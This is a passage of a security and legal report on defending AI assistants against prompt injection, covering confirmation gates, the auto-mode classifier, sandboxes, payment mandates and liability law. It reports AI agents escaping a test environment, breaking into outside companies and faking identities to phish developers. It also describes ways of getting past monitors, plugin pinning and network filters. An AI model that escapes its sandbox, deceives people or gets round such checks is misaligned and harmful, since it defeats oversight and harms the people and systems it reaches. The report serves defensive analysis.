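These results are less certain than those for FIDES because the visor is a language model. It reads tool calls that the stranger's text may have influenced, though not the text itself. The seven main attacks were written by hand and did not change during testing. One small adaptive test added text aimed at the visor, and none of those attacks succeeded, but an attacker that learns from each failure would be a much harder test. The visor might also struggle with the printer's invoice, because the owner never named a bank account that it could compare with the new number.

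### Proving who sent a message

A system that treats messages differently depending on their source has to identify that source, but names and addresses are easy to fake. Digital signatures make faking harder. The sender keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from the message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The check fails if somebody has altered the message or signed it with a different key.

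Signed A2A agent cards work this way, but signing is optional. An assistant that also accepts unsigned cards gains little, because an impostor can leave the signature out.

Websites need to identify the agents that visit them. Under Web Bot Auth, a scheme proposed at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a bot's operator publishes a public key and the bot signs its web requests. A site can then verify a visitor's claim to be a particular company's agent, and knows whom to contact if the agent misbehaves. The scheme would not have exposed the agent in the AISI incident, which posed as human developers and had no reason to sign its requests. A site could refuse all unsigned requests, but that would also shut out people using ordinary browsers.

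Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can use a policy called DMARC to authenticate a sender's address. In the invoice example, this could catch a stranger who forged the printer's exact address, but it would not catch one who wrote from a similar-looking address they owned or broke into the printer's mailbox.

A verified sender can still be hostile. The research assistant in Unit 42's demonstration needed no false identity, and a pushy travel agent has good reason to sign its messages. The flawed bot check in Anthropic's Claude Code action accepted an account's type as proof that it could be trusted. An assistant should therefore use a verified identity to look up what that sender may ask for, just as a bank lets a customer with valid identification withdraw only their own money.

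### Pinned software and Plugin4Shell

Coding tools load plugins with the developer's permissions, so where a plugin comes from matters as much as where a message comes from. A harmless plugin can turn malicious in a later update, especially if an attacker takes over the project behind it. Marketplaces try to prevent this by pinning. A reviewer approves one version, and the marketplace records its hash, a short code that identifies that version. The coding tool should then install only that version.

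In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI did not complete this check. The four coding tools requested the pinned version but did not verify that they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's project could supply different code, and the tool would still report that it had installed the approved version. According to Trent, Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a plugin without the developer doing anything.

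A marketplace could not fully solve the problem, because the check was missing from the coding tools themselves. The simple fix was for each tool to compare a plugin's code with the pin after installing it, and stop if they differed. AIR reported the flaw in June. Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell* that by 21 September Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed it but Microsoft had not. Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

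AIR sells a rival marketplace and a filter for plugins, and says neither was affected. Its figure of millions of affected agents refers to tools with the flaw, not known victims. But the flaw was real, and two of the companies fixed it. Developers who had carefully chosen reviewed plugins were exposed too.

Some plugins lacked even this protection. A month before AIR's disclosure, Red Hat (2026) warned that updates to Claude Code plugins came with no pinning or hash, so anyone who reinstalled a plugin got whatever code was there at the time. AIR describes marketplaces that did pin their plugins, so whether a plugin was pinned probably depended on where the developer got it.

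Even when a coding tool checks a pin properly, the match shows only that the code is what the reviewer approved, and the reviewer may have missed something. Pinning also delays security fixes, because each new version has to wait for another review.

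## Confirmation gates and limits on what an assistant may do

The labelling rule stops the payment to the printer's new bank account, but someone still has to decide whether to make it. A confirmation gate requires an assistant to get approval before it acts. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found such gates in 15 of 21 agent products. Developers can also limit what an assistant can do, so that less depends on approval.

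### Which actions need a gate

An action needs a confirmation gate if the principal can't easily undo it, if it costs a lot, or if it sends information to someone else. An assistant can read a calendar without asking, but it should ask before emailing a contract to a stranger, because nobody can recall the contract once it's sent. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software blocks anything on a forbidden list, allows anything on a low-risk list, and asks a person about the rest.

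*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) sorts actions into four categories for people who don't write software: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Reading changes nothing by itself, but the assistant can later leak what it read.

A rule such as "never delete" also depends on software that recognises every tool that can delete. Yan had a language model sort tools by their descriptions, then simulated "never" rules for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools they should have covered. The descriptions in this test were ordinary, but a hostile tool could have a misleading one.

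*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding tools. Sixty-five per cent wanted the tool to check with them before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted it to stop when their instructions were ambiguous.

### What the person has to see

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval request gave the user too little information because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A user who approves a routine-looking request to run a set-up script permits everything inside the script.

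*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an approval request describe the action plainly, give the reason for it, show whether the user can undo it, and let the user change the details before approving. If nobody answers, the assistant should wait. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse.

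In the invoice example, "Pay £4,200 to the printer?" would be a poor confirmation request. The owner also needs to know that the account number came from an email and differs from the one in the company's records. Software that labels data by source could supply both facts.

A manipulated assistant may also misdescribe the action it asks the principal to approve, so it is safer for ordinary software to generate the approval request from the proposed action than to let the assistant write it.

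### Approval fatigue

An approval request protects people only if they still read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent. A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that users have stopped reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they don't accept every kind of request as readily.

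Anthropic also tested attention more directly. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working in someone else's test environment and risked little, so developers on their own machines may be more careful. This difference doesn't explain why the refusal rate fell as the prompts accumulated.

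Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving agents' actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64 per cent of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed the code their tools wrote. The figure was 70 per cent among developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, and 43 per cent among those who hadn't. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and it can't show what caused the difference.

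Many users eventually turn off confirmation. In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage, the user had let the agent approve its own actions. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Wang and colleagues point out that each such click widens the assistant's access, and that current products have no systematic way to narrow it again.

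### Whether a person, a model or a rule should decide

Yan compared three ways of approving an AI assistant's actions in a simulated day with 113 participants who worked outside the software industry. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Seven went beyond its task, including buying an airport lounge pass and reading private messages. One group of participants decided on every action, a second saw only the actions that a model had not already allowed, and a third set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of Yan's four categories.

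| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval requests per person |
|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model, then the person | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The person's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The rules did worst because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. The model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the person, but people approved nearly half of them.

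The study included no attacker, and Yan, not the participants, decided which actions went too far. Most people who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm the flight allowed it, and many may have welcomed the call. The difference between the model and the rules was also not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved, because only the principal knows what they want and hostile text can fool a model used as a judge. Anthropic's and Yan's results suggest that a person's knowledge helps little if they don't apply it. A model that handles routine requests can leave the person with fewer decisions. They may then make those decisions more carefully, though Yan's participants didn't.

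### How auto mode decides

The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode is a classifier, a model that sorts proposed actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It works as follows:

1. Claude Code immediately allows actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and edits inside the project, which the developer can review and reverse. It also follows the user's own narrow permissions, but sets aside broad ones that would let any program run.
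2. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick check flags an action, the classifier reasons about it at greater length and makes the final decision.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

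The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the text that its tools return. Text on a hostile web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and Claude's explanations can't influence whether it approves an action. A separate filter scans incoming text for injections and adds a warning for Claude when it finds a likely one.

Anthropic published error rates in both directions for the version it described in March 2026:

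| Error | Test cases | Quick check only | Full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action | 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed an action that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 real actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed an attempt to send data out | 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The longer check makes auto mode much less annoying but lets dangerous actions through more often. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The 17 per cent figure is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 8 to 30 per cent.

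In Anthropic's later experiment, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands shown to the paid testers. It is clearly better than a person who approves prompts without reading them, but Anthropic concedes that it may be less safe for someone who reviews every action carefully. Rehberger's attack on auto mode showed that the classifier can also allow an ordinary-looking command that runs malware.

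Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

Auto mode makes Claude much more useful. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. New terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

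### The Rule of Two

Data theft through an assistant usually needs a way in, something worth taking and a way out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, turns this into a design rule built on three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy input;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

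Meta says an agent should have at most two of these three properties in a session until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, through human approval or some other reliable check.

An ordinary email assistant has all three properties, because it reads strangers' messages, can search the mailbox and can send replies. Cline's issue-sorting workflow also had all three, because it read issue titles that anyone could write, could reach a store shared with the release process, and could run any command. The table shows what removing each property would mean for an email assistant, based on Meta's example, and for a coding tool that sorts public bug reports.

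| Property removed | Email assistant | Coding tool |
|---|---|---|
| A: untrusted input | Reads mail only from trusted senders | Reads only reports from the project's own developers |
| B: private data and systems | Works in a test mailbox with no real mail | Works on a separate copy of the project, with no credentials |
| C: outside action | Writes drafts that a person must approve | Suggests a label from a fixed list and can do nothing else |

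Removing C reduces both assistants' usefulness the least. The user still gets drafts, and the project still gets its bug reports sorted. An email assistant that ignored strangers would miss new customers, and one without access to real mail would be useless to its owner.

Requiring users to approve drafts brings back approval fatigue, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Removing A (untrusted input) by relying on trusted senders can also fail, since an attacker can take over a trusted sender's mailbox. Meta applies the rule to one session at a time, so a planted memory can affect later sessions in which the assistant reads nothing untrusted.

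The rule is hardest to apply to an assistant that negotiates, because the assistant has to read the seller's messages, know something about what its principal wants and can afford, and reply. Its developer can keep details of the principal's salary and savings from it, but a person or another system must still check what it agrees to.

### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

A sandbox lets an assistant work freely inside fixed limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that these limits must cover both files and network connections. An assistant with unrestricted network access can send out any secret it can read, and one with unrestricted file access may be able to change the system and escape its network limits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 per cent.

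Sandboxes can also stop attacks in which the user unknowingly gives the hostile instruction. In an internal test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to run a prompt that looked like a routine request from a colleague. Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 repeats. A check that compares each action with the user's wishes could detect little, because the user had supplied the instruction. A sandbox that blocked access to those credentials or blocked the connection would have stopped the theft. OpenAI advises companies to use controls that still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

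Attackers can sometimes use a connection that the sandbox permits. Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was on the network filter's approved list. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account, and the filter allowed it. Anthropic now also checks that such requests carry the credential issued for that session.

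Anthropic's documentation warns that a sandboxed assistant can still alter any project it has permission to write to. A developer could then publish the altered code without noticing.

Narrow credentials limit the damage further. The web version of Claude Code keeps the user's GitHub credential outside the sandbox. Separate software adds it to a request only after checking, for example, that Claude is sending code to the permitted branch. A hijacked Claude can't steal the credential, though it can still send bad code to that branch. If Cline had used separate credentials for its nightly and regular versions, a thief would have been limited to the nightly one.

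*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of such limits. It tested six coding tools, all running on the model GLM-5.2, on 23 tasks that contained planted hostile material. It used different tasks for each limit and compared results with the limit on and off.

| Limit | Change in attack success, percentage points | Change in usefulness, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
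| Approval by a second model | −66.4 | −18.3 |
| No unapproved network access | −56.3 | −24.5 |
| Only listed commands allowed | −48.1 | −1.5 |
| Access only to certain files | −48.1 | +0.3 |
| Dangerous commands blocked | −40.4 | +5.2 |
| Limits on outside tools | −28.1 | +0.5 |
| Read-only mode | −7.5 | −34.0 |

Usefulness here means the share of checks on the requested work that the tool passed. It sometimes rose with a limit in place, because the attack would otherwise have spoiled the work. Almost all the loss from network limits came from steps that needed a connection, so a developer whose task needs no connection would lose very little.

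Each limit was tested on its own small set of tasks, so the table doesn't show which limits work better than others. Read-only mode looks weak partly because only 8.3 per cent of the attack checks succeeded without it. Approval by a second model made the largest difference, but 29.2 per cent of the attack checks still succeeded. Zhu and colleagues also found that a permitted command could sometimes have the same effect as a forbidden one.

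### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers ChatGPT users a stricter set of limits called Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and personal accounts began to get it in June. It is for people who may be targets of advanced attacks, such as executives and security staff, and OpenAI says most users don't need it.

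Lockdown Mode switches off or restricts the features that an attacker could use to send data out. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, and it can't download files or use agent mode. Deep Research is off too, which would have blocked Radware's ShadowLeak attack. These limits are fixed, so an attacker can't persuade ChatGPT to lift them.

Users who turn on Lockdown Mode give up many of the features that make ChatGPT an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, some risk remains, particularly from connected apps. In company workspaces, administrators decide which apps stay available, and OpenAI advises against letting an app write anything that an attacker might be able to see. The setting doesn't change network access in Codex or turn off ChatGPT's memory.

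### Signed payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a shop and a payment company check what a buyer has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls each digitally signed authorisation a mandate. The shop checks a checkout mandate to see which purchase the buyer's agent may make, and the payment company checks a payment mandate to confirm that the agent may pay for it.

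If the buyer is present, they see the final basket and price and sign to approve them. If not, they sign a set of limits in advance, such as a return flight on certain dates for no more than £200. The agent later signs for a particular ticket with its own key. The shop and the payment company use ordinary software to check the ticket and payment against the buyer's limits, even if they run AI agents themselves.

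AP2 treats any agent in the transaction as a potential attacker, so no language model may run the screen where the buyer gives consent. An agent can't reuse an advance permission for another purchase unless the previous attempt was rejected, and AP2 recommends that permissions expire as soon as the task allows.

Mandates can stop an agent from spending too much or buying something outside the limits, but they do less to prevent a bad purchase within those limits. In Schlichtkrull's flight example, the ticket with the false refund promise could have the right date and price, and a buyer who had read the same promise would probably sign for it. Each type of limit in AP2 needs an exact check, which is simple for price but much harder for value for money. Buyers may miss good offers if they set tight limits, but looser limits leave room for upselling.

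### Bad advice needs no approval

None of these limits reliably stops an assistant from misleading its user. The assistant in Barracuda's invoice example had no reason to ask for approval, because it only added a false task to a summary.

Meta says that the Rule of Two does not cover misinformation in an agent's answers. OpenAI warns that a hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer in Lockdown Mode. The planted recommendations that Microsoft found could also still affect ChatGPT's advice, because Lockdown Mode does not affect its memory.

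Asking users to approve every answer from their assistant would be pointless, since they would be approving text they were about to read anyway. Checks are more useful later, when the user acts on the advice. For example, a company can require staff to phone a supplier on a number it already holds before changing the supplier's bank details. The call takes time, but it works even if the assistant's summary is false, as long as staff don't get the phone number from the assistant.

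## Who is liable

If an employee skips that phone call and the company's money reaches a thief, neither AI system can bear the loss, because an AI is not a legal person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, starts from this point in its July 2026 statement on liability for AI harms in English private law. If the thief can't be found or can't pay, the victim may try to recover the money from the attacking agent's operator, its developer or the vendor of the manipulated assistant. If that fails, the assistant's principal bears the loss.

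The analyses that lawyers published between July and October 2026 cite no judgment or enforcement action over the manipulation of another person's AI assistant. For now, liability depends on older law that courts have yet to apply to this kind of manipulation.

### Hacking law and the operator's intent

The main hacking statutes are the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990. Both make the defendant's state of mind part of the offence.

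| Offence | Conduct | Mental element |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA: taking information | Accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intentional access |
| CFAA: fraud | Accessing a computer without authorisation to further a fraud | Knowledge and intent to defraud |
| CFAA: harmful code | Sending code or a command that damages a computer | Knowing transmission and intentional damage |
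| CFAA: damage after a break-in | Accessing a computer without authorisation and damaging it | Intentional access and reckless damage; a lesser offence needs no recklessness |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Making a computer perform a function to gain unauthorised access to data | Intent to gain access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | An unauthorised act that may impair a computer or its data | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, plus intent or recklessness about the impairment |

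A criminal who orders an agent to plant injections has the necessary intent, but it is less certain that tricking an assistant counts as unauthorised access. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab explains that hacking is usually defined as breaking into a computer by getting past its security. An injection may not get past any security, because the tricked assistant, known as a confused deputy, already has the permissions it uses. A prosecutor could reply that the attacker used the assistant to read a mailbox the attacker had no right to read. The UK wording fits this argument better, because it covers anyone who makes a computer perform a function in order to reach data. The CFAA's harmful-code offence doesn't require access, but it does require "damage", meaning harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems. Deleting a mailbox would probably qualify, but copying one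 might not.

Intent becomes the main difficulty when an agent attacks on its own initiative. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), citing reporting by WIRED and TechCrunch, describes a general consensus that neither company is likely to have violated the CFAA. The law requires intentional access, and no human decided to break in.

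Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think prosecutors have a plausible case anyway. They argue that a company is reckless if it gives a capable model hacking tasks, switches off its safeguards and leaves it connected to the outside world. But the offence they rely on requires intentional access, and recklessness is enough only for the resulting damage. The commentator seldo makes the same objection in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* and adds that attributing the intent to the model would amount to granting it personhood.

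The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite leave this gap open, because both involve software that was sent out deliberately. Robert Morris was convicted over the 1988 internet worm, a program designed to enter other people's computers, though he hadn't meant to cause the damage. In the other case, a software update from Porsche allegedly harmed a customer's car.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a prosecution would succeed. According to Tech Policy Lab, he thinks a company would have to be at least reckless, which he explains as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That is a demanding version of recklessness, closer to what US criminal law usually calls knowledge. Just Security makes the related point that the unpredictability of generative AI in general arguably shields developers from crimes that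 require knowledge or wilfulness.

In a June 2026 executive order, the US president told the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues say companies may now face exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. The order may make prosecution more likely, but an executive order cannot change the elements of an offence.

Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shopped on Amazon for users. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted a preliminary ban on the agent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court lifted the ban because the user was probably the one "accessing" Amazon, with the agent's help. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, since everything passed through the user's computer. The court said the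 result could be different if an agent has more autonomy or the company's own servers contact the website.

The ruling is least helpful in deciding who is liable when an agent picks its own victim. The Amazon users had asked for specific acts on a specific site. But if a developer's coding tool follows instructions injected by a stranger and attacks a third company, the developer never asked for the attack, and it would be odd to call them the intruder. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, suggests that Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

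### Negligence by the operator or the developer

Negligence does not require intent. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused damage of a kind the law recognises. The CFAA also allows civil claims, usually for losses of at least $5,000 in a year, but only if the defendant committed one of the same offences. It rules out claims for negligent software design. The Computer Misuse Act gives victims no civil claim.

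Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UKJT's view that, in England, a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. But if a criminal misuses the AI, its maker is unlikely to be liable unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the maker should have stopped the misuse. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the UKJT's comparison with a knife manufacturer, who is not normally liable for a stabbing because the criminal's own decision breaks the chain of causation.

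A developer may therefore be more exposed when its agent attacks a stranger's assistant unprompted than when a fraudster orders the same attack. The UKJT's statement isn't binding, though English courts will probably give it weight. It also says that makers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, so a developer and an operator could each blame the other. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that if both were careless, a claimant may sometimes need to show only that each materially contributed to the harm.

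Foreseeability is easier to prove now than it was in early July 2026. Calo says proving it "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". A claimant also doesn't always need to know what happened inside the model. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior draws a comparison with an autonomous car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the event itself. The comparison works well for an agent that emails malware to a stranger, but less well for an assistant that believed a clever lie, because careful humans believe those too.

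Liability may depend most on the type of loss. Courts in England and in most US states rarely allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss. If an attacking agent wipes a victim's computer, the victim has a reasonable chance of showing property damage. But if it persuades the victim's assistant to pay a false invoice, the victim may have no negligence claim against the agent's operator, even if the operator was plainly careless.

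### When a deal binds the principal

A human agent can bind the person they act for within the authority that person gave them, or appeared to give them. An AI assistant is not an agent in this legal sense because it is not a person, but courts can still treat its actions as its user's own.

US law settles part of the question. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in nearly every state, provides that two parties' software agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. The federal E-Sign Act adds that the software's action must be legally attributable to the person it binds. Neither law addresses cases where a stranger's text has redirected the software. The uniform act lets individuals avoid the effects of some errors they make when dealing with another party's software, such as typing 100 instead of 10, but this does not extend to errors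 made by their assistants.

Under a 2005 convention on electronic contracts from UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed it. UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. However, the other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. The Model Law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

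Under that rule, a shop that hid an instruction in its product page could not enforce the resulting sale, because it would know that the buyer did not expect to be steered. A shop that was unaware of the manipulation could probably enforce the sale, even if a third party's injection had caused the order. In Unit 42's demonstration, whoever sold the ten unwanted shares would have had no reason to suspect manipulation, so the investor would probably have to complete the purchase and pursue the attacker, the broker or the vendor for the loss.

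Older law covers lies by the seller's agent. In England and the US, a buyer can usually cancel a contract obtained by a material false statement, and often doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive. According to Slaughter and May, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a court would probably treat a chatbot on a business's website as making statements on the business's behalf. Similarly, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's wrong advice about a fare. A traveller whose assistant bought a ticket because of a false refund promise would therefore have a good argument for cancelling the purchase.

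The airline could argue that no human believed the promise. Courts have not settled whether an assistant's reliance counts as its principal's. The nearest case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020. Trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the court asked what its programmer had known when writing it. That test suits software that follows fixed rules, but it is hard to apply to a language model because nobody wrote the particular offer or lie.

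If a buyer's assistant was persuaded by flattering but accurate claims about a premium package, the buyer is probably bound by the purchase, even if it was a poor bargain, subject to any consumer right to cancel.

### Payments and leaks

Payment rules differ from contract rules, and sometimes require a bank to refund a victim who could not recover the money from anyone else. UK banks must generally refund unauthorised payments. Since October 2024 they must also reimburse many victims of authorised payment fraud, in which someone tricks a customer into making a bank transfer within the UK. That scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses, up to £85,000 per claim.

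Suppose the printing firm's customer is such a business. If the assistant puts a false bank account in its summary and an employee pays £4,200 into it, the fraudster has deceived a person through the assistant, and the scheme should apply. If the assistant makes the payment itself, the bank can object that the payment was authorised, because the company gave the assistant the means to pay, and that nobody tricked the customer, because only software read the lie. The purpose of the rules favours reimbursement, but they are worded for a human payer.

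US rules limit a consumer's losses from an unauthorised electronic transfer if the consumer reports it in time. But if a consumer gives another person a card or password, that person's transfers normally count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise. Banks will probably argue that giving an assistant access has the same effect. The consumer can reply that the attacker, not the assistant, started the transfer and had no authority to do so. Businesses get less protection, and usually bear the loss if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. A signed payment mandate would help show what the customer had permitted, though it would favour the bank if the fraudulent payment fell within the signed limits.

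A company whose assistant sends out customers' personal data may be liable to those customers under European data protection law, which requires appropriate security. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a successful hack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to show it was adequate. A company would struggle to show this if it gave an assistant the whole customer database when the assistant needed only a calendar. Private individuals who use an assistant for household purposes fall outside these rules, though they can still break a promise of confidentiality.

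A principal who is the victim may also recover less if they were careless. The UKJT's examples of contributory negligence include ignoring an AI system's warnings and failing to step in when errors first appear. Vendors will probably point to every approval prompt the user clicked through. A court should give those clicks limited weight, because few of Anthropic's paid testers noticed a dangerous command.

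### The vendor and the EU's new product rules

A user's claim against a vendor usually starts with their contract, which the vendor wrote. Users who want more than the contract offers have to rely on product liability or consumer law. In the US, Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants to argue that an agent was defectively designed because it lacked guardrails, did not require human approval for high-stakes actions or had not been tested against foreseeable misuse. They could also allege a failure to warn, which could be harder to defend against for the vendors that fixed or paid for Aonan Guan's findings without issuing a public advisory.

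The EU has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, including AI systems supplied through the cloud, and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, so the victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt.

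A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, whether it can keep learning, and which cybersecurity rules apply to it. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

An assistant that obeys a single injection is not obviously defective by this test. The vendor could cite David C's doubt that anyone can eliminate the weakness, since people may not be entitled to expect the impossible. The claimant could reply that if a vendor can't make the model resist injections, people are entitled to expect a confirmation gate or a limit on what the assistant can do. That reply is stronger for payments and deletions, where such safeguards are well known and easy to add, than for a misleading summary, which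 no gate reliably catches. A vendor could not avoid liability just by listing the danger in its documentation, since under the directive's recitals a warning cannot cure a defect.

The manufacturer of an AI assistant remains liable to the victim in full when a defect in the assistant and an attacker's act together cause the damage. The recitals give the exploitation of a cybersecurity weakness as an example. The victim's own fault can reduce the award. The manufacturer is also responsible for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply security updates.

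The directive's greatest weakness here is the range of losses it covers. Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| What the manipulated assistant does | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, as destroyed data that nobody used for professional purposes |
| Switches on a boiler and damages the house | Yes, as property damage |
| Sends a consumer's savings to a thief | No, if the loss is purely financial |
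| Leaks private emails | Not by itself; a medically recognised psychological injury would count |
| Installs malware that erases a company's code | No |

So the directive does little about money and information, the two outcomes attackers probably want most. Axios says the directive will make it easier to seek compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software, which is true of the first two rows.

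The rules make it easier for covered victims to prove their claims. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws putting the directive into effect. A victim must sue under the national law, because a directive alone does not give one private party a claim against another. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Countries may differ on whether a manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time. This should rarely matter for prompt injection, because the weakness has been public since 2022.

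Products already on the market stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Vendors replace the model inside an assistant every few months, and courts will have to decide which replacements count as substantial modifications.

The UK has no equivalent. According to Freshfields, the UKJT concluded that strict product liability probably covers AI mainly when it is built into physical goods. The Law Commission is reviewing this.

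### Applying the law to the AISI incident

AISI found no real-world harm from its agent's fake accounts and hidden instructions, so the case is more useful for testing how liability rules apply than as grounds for a lawsuit.

| Possible claim against AISI | Settled law | Open to argument |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Misuse Act offence | Somebody must have known that the access or act was unauthorised | Whether anyone at AISI knew enough |
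| Deceit | Somebody must have intended the lie or been reckless about its truth, and the victim must have suffered loss | Whether running the agent without supervision was reckless in this sense |
| Breach of GitHub's terms | A contract binds only those who agreed to it | Whether AISI agreed through its agent |
| Negligence | The claim fails without recognised damage | Whether the deception was foreseeable |

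The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* says that the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, did not immediately respond when asked whether anyone had contacted the police about potential Computer Misuse Act incidents. A prosecution looks unlikely on the published facts, because AISI's staff meant the agent to hack only a simulated network they controlled. The attack failed, but a charge of attempt would be no easier to prove, since attempts also require intent. AISI is also part of the government, and statutes bind the Crown only expressly or by necessary implication, though individual officials have no such general protection.

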